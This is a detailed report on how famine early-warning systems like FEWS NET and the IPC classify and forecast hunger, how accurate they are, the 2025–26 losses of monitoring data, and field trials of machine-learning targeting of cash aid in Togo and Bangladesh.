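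A country with no survey, or a very old one, would therefore have to spend more than these estimates suggest. In the test with smaller training sets, costs rose steeply once only a very small fraction of the data remained. Without any consumption data, officials could not train a proxy means test or know how large an equal payment had to be. A universal basic income at the poverty line is the only policy in the table that needs no consumption survey, and it costs about five times as much as the targeted transfers.

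## How famine warning systems work and how accurate they have been

One failed rainy season can leave a district short of food within months, long before a new national survey could show it. Aid agencies therefore rely on warning systems that combine quick, partial measurements with expert judgement. The best known are the US-funded FEWS NET and the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, charities and other organisations. Both use the five-phase IPC scale. IPC analyses guided about $6 billion of humanitarian aid a year as of 2023, according to *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Lentz, Michelson and colleagues, 2025).

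### From field reports to a phase

Interviewers ask households what they ate in the past week, whether they skipped meals or borrowed food, and whether they sold animals or tools to get by. Other staff record market prices and measure children, while satellites track rainfall and crop and pasture growth. Analysts have to combine these measurements to assign a phase, because none of them is enough by itself.

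In each IPC country, a working group of analysts from government, UN agencies and charities meets privately two to four times a year. The members compare the survey indicators, which often conflict, and consider other evidence on prices, fighting and natural disasters. They follow IPC protocols to agree on the share of people in each phase in each area, usually rounded to the nearest 5%.

FEWS NET's own analysts decide its classifications, without needing the agreement of national partners. Each month, they start from the current situation, make assumptions about how households' food and income will change, and project the results up to eight months ahead (Button, 2026, *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*). Climate scientists review the rainfall assumptions, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *How climate forecasts strengthen food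 security*. The analysts also list events that would change the forecast. In June 2026, for example, they warned that several areas of southern Somalia would face a risk of famine if flooding was extreme.

The table describes households in each phase and gives the malnutrition rates that USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2022) associates with an area in that phase.

| Phase | Situation of households | Acute malnutrition in the area |
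|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Can meet food and other basic needs | Below 5% |
| 2. Stressed | Have just enough food but cannot afford some other necessities | 5–10% |
| 3. Crisis | Go short of food, or avoid it only by selling things they need to earn a living | 10–15% |
| 4. Emergency | Have large food shortages, with very high malnutrition and extra deaths | 15–30% |
| 5. Catastrophe or Famine | Have almost no food and face starvation | 30% or more |

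An area's phase is the most severe one for which at least 20% of its people are in that phase or worse. Suppose 30% of a district's people are in Phase 3, 12% in Phase 4 and 3% in Phase 5. Then 45% are in Phase 3 or worse but only 15% are in Phase 4 or worse, so the district is classified as Phase 3, even though some of its families are starving.

### The three famine thresholds

The IPC classifies an area as in famine only if there is evidence that at least 20% of people face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation or from malnutrition and disease (FEWS NET, 2024). In a district of 100,000 people, that death rate means at least 20 deaths a day.

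Interviewers can ask about food by phone where networks work, but someone has to measure a child in person. Dawn reports that the IPC prefers to use weight and height, but uses upper-arm circumference where conditions are too difficult.

Counting deaths also takes fieldwork where official registers miss most of them. Survey teams ask families who has died recently, and they need a large sample. At the famine threshold, a survey covering 3,000 people over 90 days would find 54 deaths on average, and chance alone could put the estimated rate anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day. With 500 people, the survey would find only nine deaths on average, and the range would be about 0.7 to 3.3, too wide to tell a famine from an emergency.

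If fighting keeps survey teams out of an area, the IPC can classify it as "Famine Likely" when incomplete evidence suggests famine. Agencies can then act without waiting for a full survey, but nobody knows how many people are dying.

### How often forecasts match later assessments

No full count of hungry people exists, so researchers check each hunger forecast against the phase that the same system assigned when the forecast period arrived.

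*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) checked FEWS NET's projections for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020. The projections were right 84% of the time, but accuracy dropped sharply as hunger worsened, and the wrong projections tended to be too severe. *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (Bertetti and colleagues, 2024) evaluated reports since 2016 from 24 African countries and Yemen. It divided districts into zones where people make a living in similar ways and found an accuracy of 78%. Most of the wrong projections were off by one phase.

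Repeating the phase from the previous report, about four months earlier, was right 76% of the time, nearly as often as the analysts' forecasts. Repeating the phase from the same season a year earlier was right 67% of the time. On this measure, using a recent assessment instead of a year-old one raised accuracy by nine percentage points, and the analysts' forecasting raised it by another two. But the average covers many places where little changed, and forecasts matter most in the few places where hunger suddenly worsens. Analysts may also be slow to change a phase they assigned themselves, which would make repeating the previous phase look more accurate than it is.

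Accuracy was lowest where aid agencies most need it, at 57% in Somalia and 60% in South Sudan, compared with about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon. Uganda is easy to forecast because it is usually in Phase 1. In Somalia in late 2019, after a long drought, far more rain fell than forecasters had expected, and flash floods drove people from their homes. Outbreaks of fighting caused most of the errors in South Sudan. An earlier study of the Horn of Africa, which Bertetti and colleagues review, also traced the vast majority of errors to unforeseen climate disasters and conflict.

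More data did not prevent these errors. FEWS NET's accuracy was about 3% lower from 2020 onwards than in 2017–2019, although Bertetti and colleagues say the data had become better and more frequent. The largest drop came in mid-2020, when analysts overestimated the short-term effect of COVID-19 and predicted emergencies in Yemen and Sudan that did not occur. Analysts cannot foresee a battle or pandemic from a survey of present conditions, but a survey can help them detect the damage sooner.

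*Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to directly compare FEWS NET's forecasts with the IPC's, using data for Somalia from 2017 to 2025. FEWS NET's projections matched its later assessments 61.8% of the time and the IPC's matched 64.5%, according to *New Paper*, a summary from HeiGIT, the researchers' institute. The two systems' assessments of current conditions were almost identical on average, but FEWS NET projected the Emergency and Famine phases much more often. This difference matters because some aid programmes release money automatically when a forecast reaches a set phase.

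Some forecasts that appear to overestimate hunger may have helped prevent it. If a warning prompts food deliveries and hunger then stays below the forecast, the forecast counts as an error. In UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates severity food insecurity*, Hope Michelson, one of the researchers behind the undercount study, says of such warnings that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong". Analysts may also prefer to err on the severe side, since wasting money on a false alarm is better than missing a famine in which people die.

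Forecasts can also be too low. After poor rains and rising costs, IPC's *Somalia* (2026) put six million people in Phase 3 or worse for April to June 2026, over half a million more than the IPC's first projection.

### Evidence that official analyses undercount hungry people

In 2021 the IPC asked Lentz and colleagues for an evaluation, and they found signs that its working groups underestimate hunger. Donors have long suspected the IPC of exaggerating. Many of the more than 20 humanitarian officials and analysts the researchers interviewed thought the groups inflated their numbers to attract funding.

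The researchers grouped 9,394 area assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023 by the share of people placed in Phase 3 or worse (5%, 10% and so on). An area enters Phase 3 when that share reaches 20%. If this threshold had no effect on the assessments, the counts should follow a smooth curve. But 46% more assessments than expected were at 15%, while 15% fewer than expected were at 25% and 19% fewer at 30%. The working groups seem to have placed many borderline areas just below the crisis threshold. The researchers estimate that this left out about 16 million people.

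This test needs no ground truth, but it detects errors only near the threshold and cannot show which areas have them. The researchers therefore also examined 1,849 assessments for which they had the survey indicators the working groups had used. Each indicator implies a share of people in Phase 3 or worse. Suppose four indicators imply 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in one area. The average is 25%, which would put the area in Phase 3, but the working group might settle on 15% and leave it in Phase 2.

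Across these assessments, the working groups counted 226.9 million people in Phase 3 or worse, while the averages implied 293.1 million. By that standard, the IPC missed about one in five of these people. The groups undercounted more than they overcounted in 25 of 27 rounds of analysis. The gap was wider where the indicators disagreed more, which suggests that analysts choose lower numbers when the evidence is unclear. The researchers found no undercount of people in Phase 4 or worse, where the IPC's guidance is more straightforward.

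The average of the indicators is not ground truth either. Eating wild foods, for example, is normal in some places and a sign of desperation in others, so a working group may have good local reasons to discount an indicator. Dropping any single indicator did not change the conclusion, but several could overstate hunger at the same time. The study gives strong evidence that working groups estimate less hunger than their own survey data indicate, and weaker evidence that the true number of hungry people is at least a fifth higher than they estimate. Lentz and colleagues doubt that more data alone would resolve the question, because no indicator fully measures hunger and people still have to interpret the indicators.

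### Machine-learning forecasts

The most extensive test of machine learning is *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026), by a team with members from the European Commission, the IPC, the UN and the World Bank. The team assembled monthly data for areas in 80 countries from 2007 to 2024, including rainfall, food prices, conflict and displacement. They trained models on the phases assigned by FEWS NET or the IPC and its West African counterpart, and predicted whether an area would be in Phase 3 or worse three, six or nine months later. To imitate real use, they always trained on earlier months and tested on later ones.

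Each model received a score from 0 to 1 for how well it found crises without raising false alarms. Random guessing scores the share of cases that are crises, typically about 0.50 in the IPC data and 0.35 in the FEWS NET data. In areas whose status had changed at some point, the best model scored 0.87 on IPC data and 0.84 on FEWS NET data. It also did better than a rule that assumes no change since the last assessment. The test somewhat favoured the model, because the no-change rule misses every change by design and one of the measures rewards probabilities over a plain yes or no. This comparison did not include analysts' forecasts for the same months.

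Without the previous assessment, the models that could handle missing data scored at most seven percentage points lower. This is good evidence that AI could help where assessments have lapsed, since rainfall, prices and other records provided most of the information the models needed. But the models had learned from thousands of past assessments, and the researchers could test them only in places and months that had been assessed.

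The models could not reliably predict the most urgent outcomes, which were Phase 4 or worse and when an area's hunger would deepen into a crisis. Such cases made up less than 5% of the data in half of the tests, so the models had few examples to learn from. Crises were also hard to predict in countries where they were rare. The score for Nigeria with IPC-type data was only 0.429, despite more than 11,000 test cases.

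The models may mostly be distinguishing places that are often in crisis from places that seldom are. That would help explain why their accuracy hardly changed between three and nine months ahead. Outbreaks of fighting contributed little to the predictions, although the researchers estimate that an outbreak raises the probability of a crisis three months later by about 2 to 5 percentage points. The average level of food prices was the most useful predictor but had no detectable effect on the probability of a crisis, while sudden price rises did.

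Seyffer and colleagues cite two other studies that compared models with analysts. In one, a 2024 model forecast IPC phases up to 12 months ahead and did about as well as FEWS NET in areas where people depend on livestock. In the other, a 2019 model predicted crises faster than the consensus process and sometimes more accurately.

News reports may reveal a sudden change before the next survey. *Predicting food crises using news streams* used FEWS NET's district phases in 37 countries as its labels. The developers of a news-based system covering 37 countries wrote on PreventionWeb that it predicts IPC phases up to 12 months ahead with 46% higher accuracy than existing systems. That relative gain could mean a rise from 50% to 73%, or from 10% to less than 15%. The World Bank's ZeroHungerAI project also uses large language models to turn local news into frequent indicators of hunger, according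 to *AI and Global Food Security*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Where fighting or censorship has silenced local reporters, these models have less text to analyze.

A crisis model developed with support from UN agencies and technology companies is in use in Somalia and Yemen. Food Tank's *Seeing the Signs* (2025) reports that it captures past crisis conditions with about 80% accuracy. That figure means little unless we know how often crises occurred. If three-quarters of the cases were crises, predicting a crisis every time would be 75% accurate. The *Somalia Joint Monitoring Report* of June 2026 projected more people in IPC Phase 4, mainly because food prices had risen, but warned that IPC estimates based on observed outcomes might differ substantially for the same places.

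The World Food Programme's HungerMap forecasts over a shorter period. CSIS describes a pilot in four countries that uses data on food security, farming, climate, conflict and the economy to predict food consumption in each region over the next 60 days. The map also shows recent survey results on what people eat and how they cope with shortages. CSIS gives no accuracy figures for the pilot, so it is unclear whether its forecasts are more accurate than assuming the latest survey results won't change.

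### Learning from expert judgements

Most of these models learn from phases, which are expert judgements. Suppose 25% of a district's people are in crisis, but the working group sees conflicting indicators, settles on 15% and assigns Phase 2. Tested against that label, a model that correctly predicts a crisis is marked as raising a false alarm. If working groups often underestimate crises, models trained on their phases will learn to do the same, and a model could score perfectly while repeating the experts' mistakes.

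An undercount is more serious because it does not average out over many cases the way random noise in survey labels tends to. Testing on more phase classifications from the same working groups will not reveal it. If analysts start to use a model's forecasts as evidence in their meetings, their classifications and the forecasts will agree more often even if neither becomes more accurate.

AI might still make the judgements more consistent. Lentz and colleagues cite research showing that working groups have weighted the indicators differently over time, even within one country, so the same phase can correspond to very different survey results. A fixed rule would apply the same weights each time. The World Food Programme already has an algorithm-driven tool for classifying households, whereas the IPC classifies whole areas by consensus (Rose and Collins, 2025, *CARI and IPC Alignment Study*).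 But consistent weights can still be wrong, and choosing better ones requires an independent measure of who is hungry.

Researchers can avoid relying on expert labels by predicting something that fieldworkers record directly. The HungerMap pilot predicts food consumption, and CSIS describes a tool that the University of California, Berkeley, developed with Kenya's drought authority to forecast acute malnutrition. Researchers can check these forecasts against the next round of interviews or child measurements, but food consumption and acute malnutrition are each only part of what a phase is meant to describe.

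### The debate in 2026

In *Using AI to Fight World Hunger*, a September 2026 CSIS report, Swanson, Curtis and colleagues write that AI lets warning systems collect more kinds of data and analyse them faster and more accurately. They say it can also combine sources in fragile regions with little data, in ways that are difficult or impossible for people alone, and trigger pre-approved aid as soon as a crisis begins. They cite no accuracy studies for these benefits, and they call for sustained funding for data collection. Google's charitable arm funded the work.

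A month earlier, in *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution*, the University of Maryland had announced a Nature Food commentary, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security*. Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues (2026) favour selective use of AI under expert oversight, recommend independent audits of models and oppose publishing forecasts that no analyst has reviewed. They warn that models can perform badly where data are poor, miss new kinds of threat and fail to detect unreliable or manipulated information. In conflict zones, armed groups may deliberately alter the data, according to *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security* from WorldPop, the institute of one of the commentary's authors.

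Several people who work for FEWS NET co-wrote the commentary, and they have an interest in the outcome because FEWS NET faces pressure to cut costs by using AI. But Machefer, who builds such models, and Inbal Becker-Reshef, who runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, also co-wrote it. The commentary's warning about new threats fits the record, although human analysts also failed to foresee floods, fighting and the effects of the pandemic.

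The two sides agree on much of what AI can do with existing information. FEWS NET already uses language models to search thousands of old reports for links between events and hunger, and WorldPop reports that such models save hours of manual work in digitising agricultural records. The two sides disagree more about places with little data. CSIS emphasises AI's ability to combine sources, while Anderson and colleagues emphasise its errors. Combining sources helps only if they contain the missing fact. Button reports that FEWS NET tried to count livestock in East Africa from satellite images, but the satellites passed over at noon, when the cattle were sheltering under trees. A better model could not have counted the hidden animals in those images, but someone who knew the area could explain why the fields looked empty.

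## What happened when hunger data were lost and when warnings went unheeded

Hunger monitoring shrank in 2025 and 2026, while donors gave little money in response to several clear warnings. These events offer a rough test of whether missing data limit aid more than lack of money, poor access or politics do.

### The interruptions of FEWS NET

FEWS NET went offline in January 2025, when the US government froze foreign aid, and returned in June. Bo Andree and colleagues at the World Bank note that the outage disrupted two of the year's three regular assessment rounds, so their preliminary estimate of hunger in 2025 drew on only one. When FEWS NET (2025) announced its return, it expected to need several more months to restore full coverage and fill the gaps in its data. Satellites had kept recording rainfall, but some gaps were permanent because an interviewer cannot reliably find out in July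 what a family ate during one week in March.

NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that FEWS NET left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen out of a regular outlook on food aid needs in August 2026, and that its Somalia page had no updates after July. Rockefeller Foundation president Rajiv Shah wrote in *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah* (2026) that 38.1 million people in those three countries were expected to face Phase 3 hunger or worse that year. The State Department told NPR that coverage had always varied with need, access, cost and policy priorities. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former US aid official who runs Refugees International, suspected that the government did not want its own system to document the damage from its aid cuts.

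On 31 August the State Department said reporting on the three countries would resume in September. It is unclear whether it did. In November, *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (Roberts, 2026) cited a FEWS NET warning of famine in southern Somalia if floods were severe. But that warning matches the one in FEWS NET's *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026), published in June, before the pause.

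The pause probably did less harm where others were still collecting data. In Somalia, the IPC kept working. Reuters' *Thousands of displaced in southwest Somalia could be in famine by year-end* (2026) reported the IPC's September warning that thousands of displaced people in the southwest could face famine by the end of the year if floods were worse than expected and aid stayed insufficient. Two months later, the IPC had new data on food, malnutrition, deaths and displacement, and its *Millions face high levels of acute food insecurity and malnutrition* (2026) withdrew the famine warning for displaced people around the town of Baidoa because the severe floods had not come.

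Yemen had no such substitute in the areas held by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the capital. *UN warns hunger will deepen in the Middle East* (Fahmy, 2026) reports that no recent assessment exists for those areas. The last nationwide projection, which ran through February 2026, put 18.3 million people in Phase 3 or worse, and heavy fighting has resumed since then.

### The fall in coverage

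The *Global Report on Food Crises 2026*, by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Food Programme (WFP), selected 65 countries and territories. Eighteen of them lacked hunger data that met its technical requirements, the worst coverage in ten years. In eight of the 18, including Ethiopia, Burkina Faso and Cuba, the gap covered the whole country. In the other ten, it covered only displaced people, such as refugees in Rwanda.

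Andree and colleagues estimated that 44 million of the 335 million people in crisis-affected areas, or about one in eight, lived in countries without eligible data. The 44 million is uncertain because it describes places without adequate data, but one in eight is a better estimate than their statement that nearly one in three people in these areas were outside official monitoring. The larger figure probably comes from the 18 gaps among 65 countries and territories, which is 28% of the places rather than of the people.

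Monitoring also shrank in places that still had it. WFP's household interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025, and FAO's from about 170,000 to 118,000. In Zambia, hunger analyses covered about 40% fewer people in 2026 than in 2025. In West and Central Africa, only two of 18 countries had newly collected data to support the March 2026 analysis.

Lost coverage also made hunger appear to fall. FAO and WFP counted 296 million people in Phase 3 or worse in 2024 and 266 million in 2025, a drop of 30 million. But more than 27 million of the people counted in 2024 were in five countries or displaced groups that had no new estimate in 2025. In the places with data, the share of people in Phase 3 or worse hardly changed, going from 22.7% to 22.9%. The agencies explained this in their report, but a donor who saw only the totals could have concluded that less aid was needed.

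### What models did in the gap

Statistical models kept producing estimates while field data declined. The World Bank continued to forecast severe hunger, using a partly modelled food price series where official inflation figures were missing. Somalia's statistics office published modelled risk alerts for each district. The continued output does not show that these estimates were accurate.

The crisis models of Machefer and colleagues did only somewhat worse without a previous assessment, which suggests that a model could cover a gap of several months reasonably well. Researchers could test this more realistically by using a model trained on data up to January 2025 to estimate hunger for the months in 2025 when FEWS NET was offline, then comparing the results with IPC assessments from countries where fieldwork continued. Nobody appears to have published such a test. In IFPRI's *When crises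 disappear from view* (2026), Jean-Martin Bauer and Steven Were Omamo accept that AI and satellites can help fill gaps, but argue that sound decisions still depend on regular household data.

Nor does anyone appear to have measured how many people died or went hungry because data were missing. Center for Global Development's *Congress*, an appeal to American lawmakers, gives a rough estimate for the loss of aid. WFP's funding fell by 34% in 2025, and the agency had warned that cuts could take aid from 3 million people in Phase 4 and push 13.7 million from Phase 3 into Phase 4. Suppose daily deaths per 10,000 people rose from 1 to 2 in the Phase 4 group and from 0.5 to 1 in the other. The extra deaths would be:

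3,000,000 × 1/10,000 + 13,700,000 × 0.5/10,000 = 300 + 685 = 985 a day

The death rates are assumptions, and the calculation would give the same answer if every survey had continued.

### Somalia's famine in 2011

Somalia's 2011 famine is the best-known case of a disaster that forecasters predicted. From August 2010, FEWS NET and a UN food security unit warned that a La Niña weather pattern would probably bring poor rains. The rains at the end of the year failed. In March 2011 analysts warned that famine could follow if the next rains also failed, and those rains were very poor. On 20 July the UN declared famine in two regions of southern Somalia, and later in others.

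The epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated in 2013 that the crisis caused about 258,000 extra deaths between October 2010 and April 2012. About half of the dead were children under five. Deaths peaked at about 30,000 a month between May and October 2011, so tens of thousands of people had probably died before the declaration.

Oxfam and Save the Children found in a 2012 review of the response that the first warnings came in August 2010, but a full-scale response began only in July 2011, after malnutrition had passed emergency levels and the crisis was in the news. Access was also a serious obstacle. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had banned WFP, while American counter-terrorism rules made aid agencies afraid of prosecution if supplies reached the group.

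A more accurate forecast would not have removed the ban or the legal risk, but it might have persuaded some donors to act sooner, since many waited for certainty. Months of forecasts had not led to a surge in funding, but one followed the declaration in July, which rested on surveys of malnutrition and deaths. Measurement therefore influenced donors, but only once it showed that many people were already dying.

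According to FEWS NET's *Agropastoral areas in and around Bay face a risk of Famine* (2026), failed seasons in the later droughts of 2016/17 and 2022/23 would probably also have led to famine without a large and sustained increase in food aid. This comparison is good evidence that aid prevented famine, although the three droughts differed in other ways.

### The El Niño of 2026

Donors faced a similar choice in 2026 over El Niño, a warming of the Pacific Ocean that disrupts weather worldwide. Forecasters knew months ahead which regions were likely to face drought or floods. On 18 June, FAO and WFP asked for $202 million, about $23 per person, to protect 8.8 million people in 22 countries before the damage occurred. By 25 September they had received about $40 million, a fifth of the total, according to Roberts.

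More money came on 21 October, when the UN's emergency fund released over $50 million for 11 countries. The UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, called the next two weeks the critical time to act. A day later, Oxfam counted about $450 million available worldwide to prepare for and respond to this El Niño. During the comparable El Niño of 2015–16, agencies asked for $5 billion and raised about $2 billion.

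By then, many harvests had already failed. In Karamoja, in northeastern Uganda, the rains stopped in late May, and by October drought had destroyed about 98% of crops. In the dry belt of Central America, the year's first growing season was the driest in four decades, and many areas lost more than 75% of their crops, according to FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* (2026). Early funding could have provided drought-tolerant seed, animal feed or cash before families sold their belongings.

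Donors had some reason to hesitate, because a weather forecast does not show which families will go hungry, and the worst case may never happen. Shah cites studies in which each dollar spent before a food crisis saves up to $7 later. If a dollar spent early saves $7 when disaster strikes and nothing otherwise, it pays for itself if the chance of disaster is above one in seven. If it saves only $2, the chance has to be above one in two. Better forecasts are therefore most useful when early action brings modest savings.

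The false alarm in Baidoa shows that preparing for a disaster that does not happen can still do good. The severe floods never came, but the displaced people there remained in Phase 4, so food sent because of the warning would still have reached people who needed it.

### When forecasts released money

Somalia's National Preparedness Plan shows that data can release money quickly. The Somalia National Bureau of Statistics' *Somalia Joint Monitoring Report Issue 4* (2025) combined data up to November 2025 with district-level models of food and nutrition risks. It issued 41 critical alerts for November, up from 31 in October, and estimated that about 1.7 million people lived in areas at risk of Phase 4 or worse.

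In February 2026 the government activated the plan for the first time, with support from this monitoring. Andree and colleagues report that the activation brought $50 million from a World Bank crisis fund for early response, alongside a $35 million grant for a related project and €63 million from the European Union. FAO, WFP and others began coordinating work to protect 1.8 million children at risk of acute malnutrition.

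The sums were small compared with the need. In the same month, the IPC estimated that 6.5 million Somalis were acutely hungry, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, according to UN News' *Number of People Going Hungry Nearly Doubles in a Year* (2026). The $50 million came to less than $8 for each hungry person. Aid increased significantly from April to June but reached only 12% of people in Phase 3 or worse, according to ARY News' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022* (2026).

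It is also hard to know how much of the money depended on the monitoring. Andree and colleagues say only that the data "supported" the activation, and they work for the institution that provided the $50 million. The drought was already severe, so donors might have paid anyway, perhaps later. Still, officials had a plan and a funding source ready when the alerts came, and they used a partly modelled estimate without waiting for a new national survey.

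In Honduras, an El Niño forecast also triggered the release in March 2026 of $4 million that the UN's emergency fund had set aside in advance, for up to 65,000 people. In September, after the first harvest had failed almost completely in the dry region, the UN and its partners appealed for $60 million to help 538,000 people, more than eight times as many as the early plan had covered.

Detailed forecasts can also guide aid to the right places. Colin Thomas-Jensen, who advised USAID in 2024, told NPR that FEWS NET data helped officials choose towns and counties in Sudan's Nuba Mountains for food airdrops. Planes, food and money were available, so it mattered that officials knew where to send them. He did not say how the airdrops would have differed without the data.

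### When those in power block measurement

Some hunger data are missing because people in power do not allow others to collect or publish them. In June 2021, during the war in Tigray, IPC analysts estimated that more than 350,000 people in northern Ethiopia were in Phase 5. The Ethiopian government did not endorse the finding, and the IPC's work in the country stopped. Ethiopia was still among the countries without usable data in the 2026 food crisis report.

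Outside analysts can still make forecasts. FEWS NET expects parts of Tigray, Amhara and Afar to reach Phase 4 in early 2027 because of drought and conflict, according to allAfrica's *Drought, Conflict Threaten Emergency-Level Food Insecurity in Tigray, Amhara, Afar* (2026). Such forecasts can alert aid agencies and make a crisis harder to deny. But FAO and WFP require the organisations involved to agree to estimates, and a forecast cannot replace weighing children or counting deaths. A government that rejects a survey can reject a model even more easily, by pointing out that nobody has checked it on the ground.

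Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Data* reports that the Houthis closed UN offices in the areas of Yemen they control. They had also suspended aid delivery and distribution. IPC data for these areas had resumed only in 2025, after a two-year gap. A model could estimate hunger there from food prices, satellite images and phone calls, but agencies would still need permission to deliver food.

Michelle Jurkovich, who studies food aid at the University of Massachusetts Boston, told NPR that hunger monitoring loses credibility if governments can influence it, including by deciding where people may collect data. She therefore favours independent systems such as FEWS NET. But the American government's decision to pause reporting on three countries shows that a system independent of the affected government may still depend on its funder.

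How much a cheaper technical method could help depends on why the data are missing. FAO and WFP list difficulty getting authorisation, limited funding and low priority as the main causes. They attribute five gaps to limited funding: the Republic of the Congo, migrants in Peru, and refugees in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire and Togo. Cheaper interviews could help in those five cases. They give no cause for most of the other gaps, so their report doesn't show how many would remain if data collection cost almost nothing.

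### Separating lost data from lost aid

The recent cuts are poor evidence of what losing data does on its own, because they reduced aid at the same time. In the five places with the most severe hunger crises, funding for food and nutrition aid fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025. In *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* (Schoenthaler, 2026), FAO official Conor Elliott said the cuts were also undermining the collection of data needed to assess the crisis.

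In Somalia, the aid cuts came well before the pause in FEWS NET's reporting. The US government froze nearly all humanitarian aid to the country in January 2026. WFP had fed about 2 million Somalis a month with American support, but by August it was feeding 350,000, on half rations. For lack of money, 205 clinics that treated malnourished children closed. If child deaths rose in 2026, the loss of food aid and clinics could explain the increase even if the missing forecasts had no effect.

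The 2025 outage may offer a better comparison. It simultaneously affected every country FEWS NET covered, but only some of them also had regular IPC assessments. Researchers could compare how well aid matched need in the two groups before and after the outage, allowing for differences in aid cuts. They would need an independent measure of need, such as child malnutrition or deaths. The DHS would have supplied some of those measurements, but the US government ended that programme a month after FEWS NET went offline.

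## Field trials of AI in cash aid, health care and schooling

Field trials can separate causes that the recent cuts mixed together. Researchers can give an AI tool to some clinicians or villages but not others, or compare several ways of choosing recipients under the same budget. Some trials involve officials who must divide money among people they know little about, while others involve clinicians, teachers or farmers who seek advice on a situation they can describe themselves.

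### Togo's Novissi programme

In April 2020, Togo's government launched Novissi, which sent emergency cash to people's mobile phones during the COVID-19 lockdowns. The country had no register of poor households, and its latest census, from 2011, contained nothing on wealth. The government first used the occupations listed in its voter register to pay about 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they then helped the government and the charity GiveDirectly reach the rural poor:

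1. They averaged a satellite-based wealth map over each of Togo's 397 cantons, the smallest administrative units, and the government limited the programme to the poorest 100.
2. The national statistics institute interviewed mobile subscribers in those cantons by phone for two weeks in September 2020. Each interview took about 40 minutes, and 8,915 were usable.
3. The researchers matched the answers to phone companies' records and trained a model to predict a person's poverty from their phone use.
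4. They applied the model to other subscribers, and the government paid the applicants with the lowest predicted living standards.

The money covered 29% of people in the eligible areas. The model missed 53% of the poorest 29%. Choosing whole prefectures, the next level up from cantons, would have missed 61%, and a lottery would have missed about 70%. The government's original occupation rule would have missed 78%, because informal workers were not the poorest people in the countryside.

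Machine learning identified the poorest people much better than a simple rule using the same phone records. Paying those who spent least on calls and texts would have reached only 32% of the poorest. But the labels were approximate. Interviewers could not measure consumption in a 40-minute call, so the researchers defined the "true" poor with a proxy means test, which accounts for about 48% of the variation in consumption.

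The labels also had to be recent. When either the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10% to 14%, a loss nearly as large as the model's advantage over targeting by area. Björkegren and Blumenstock (2023) write in *Technology for Development* that the project involved interviewing tens of thousands of people to match the system to local ideas of poverty.

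Many poor people never registered, so the model could not select them. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. About 29% of eligible people therefore completed registration, so even a perfect model would have missed roughly seven in ten. Phone ownership was another barrier. In rural areas, 71% of men but only 33% of women had a phone, although people could register by using their own SIM card in a borrowed phone.

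### Phone records against a household questionnaire

Togo could not have sent interviewers to every household during the pandemic. To see what it lost by relying on phones, Aiken's team simulated a nationwide programme using an earlier survey that had measured consumption in person. In 2023, GiveDirectly paid about $300 each to 22,000 households in southern Bangladesh. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) uses that programme to compare targeting methods directly. The researchers had a census of 106,000 households, phone records from all four mobile operators and consumption interviews with 5,006 households. They also held meetings in 180 neighbourhoods, where residents ranked one another from poorest to richest.

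The table shows what share of the poorest people or households each method found. The target group was the poorest 29% in Togo and the poorest 21% in Bangladesh.

| Method | Rural Togo, 2020 | All of Togo, simulated | Southern Bangladesh, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30% | 29% | 21% |
| Choosing the poorest small areas | 33% | 48% | 24% |
| Community meetings | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
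| Phone records and machine learning | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| Household questionnaire | Not tested | 63% | 52% |

The questionnaire, a proxy means test, did much better than phone records in both countries. In the nationwide simulation for Togo, even a rule that paid only agricultural workers would have reached 52% of the poorest, slightly more than the phone model. In Bangladesh, the map used to choose areas, which combined satellite data with administrative records, was barely better than random selection. The programme covered a small region where most areas were similarly poor, so the differences that mattered for targeting were between households in the same area.

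In the Bangladeshi test, the choice of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. With the same 45 questionnaire items, four statistical methods found between 48% and 52% of the poorest households, and ordinary linear regression found 51%. Replacing phone records with the questionnaire raised the share from 32% to 52%. Using both sources was generally no better than using the questionnaire alone. None of these tests used the general-purpose AI systems of late 2026, but they suggest the phone records lacked much of the necessary information.

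*Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) describes a test in Afghanistan of whether phone records could identify households eligible for a government programme for the ultra-poor. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random eligible household as poorer than a random ineligible one, so guessing scores 0.5. Phone records scored 0.68, an asset index 0.73 and measured consumption 0.71. Phone records therefore came close to the standard methods there, but even the results of a full consumption interview often did not match the programme's classification of who was ultra-poor. Officials would have to agree on what they mean by poverty before better data could remove those errors.

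A less accurate method can be the better choice if it leaves enough extra money for recipients, but in Bangladesh, using phone records did not save enough to make up for the additional mistakes. Both methods needed the consumption interviews, which cost $46,600, and asking every household the questionnaire raised the total to $177,900. With a budget of $5 million, the programme could pay 21,000 households $236 each using phone records or $229 each using the questionnaire. Aiken and colleagues used a formula that gives more weight to money received by poorer people, and estimated that the questionnaire achieved 58.5% of the benefit possible with perfect information, compared with 45.1% for phone records.

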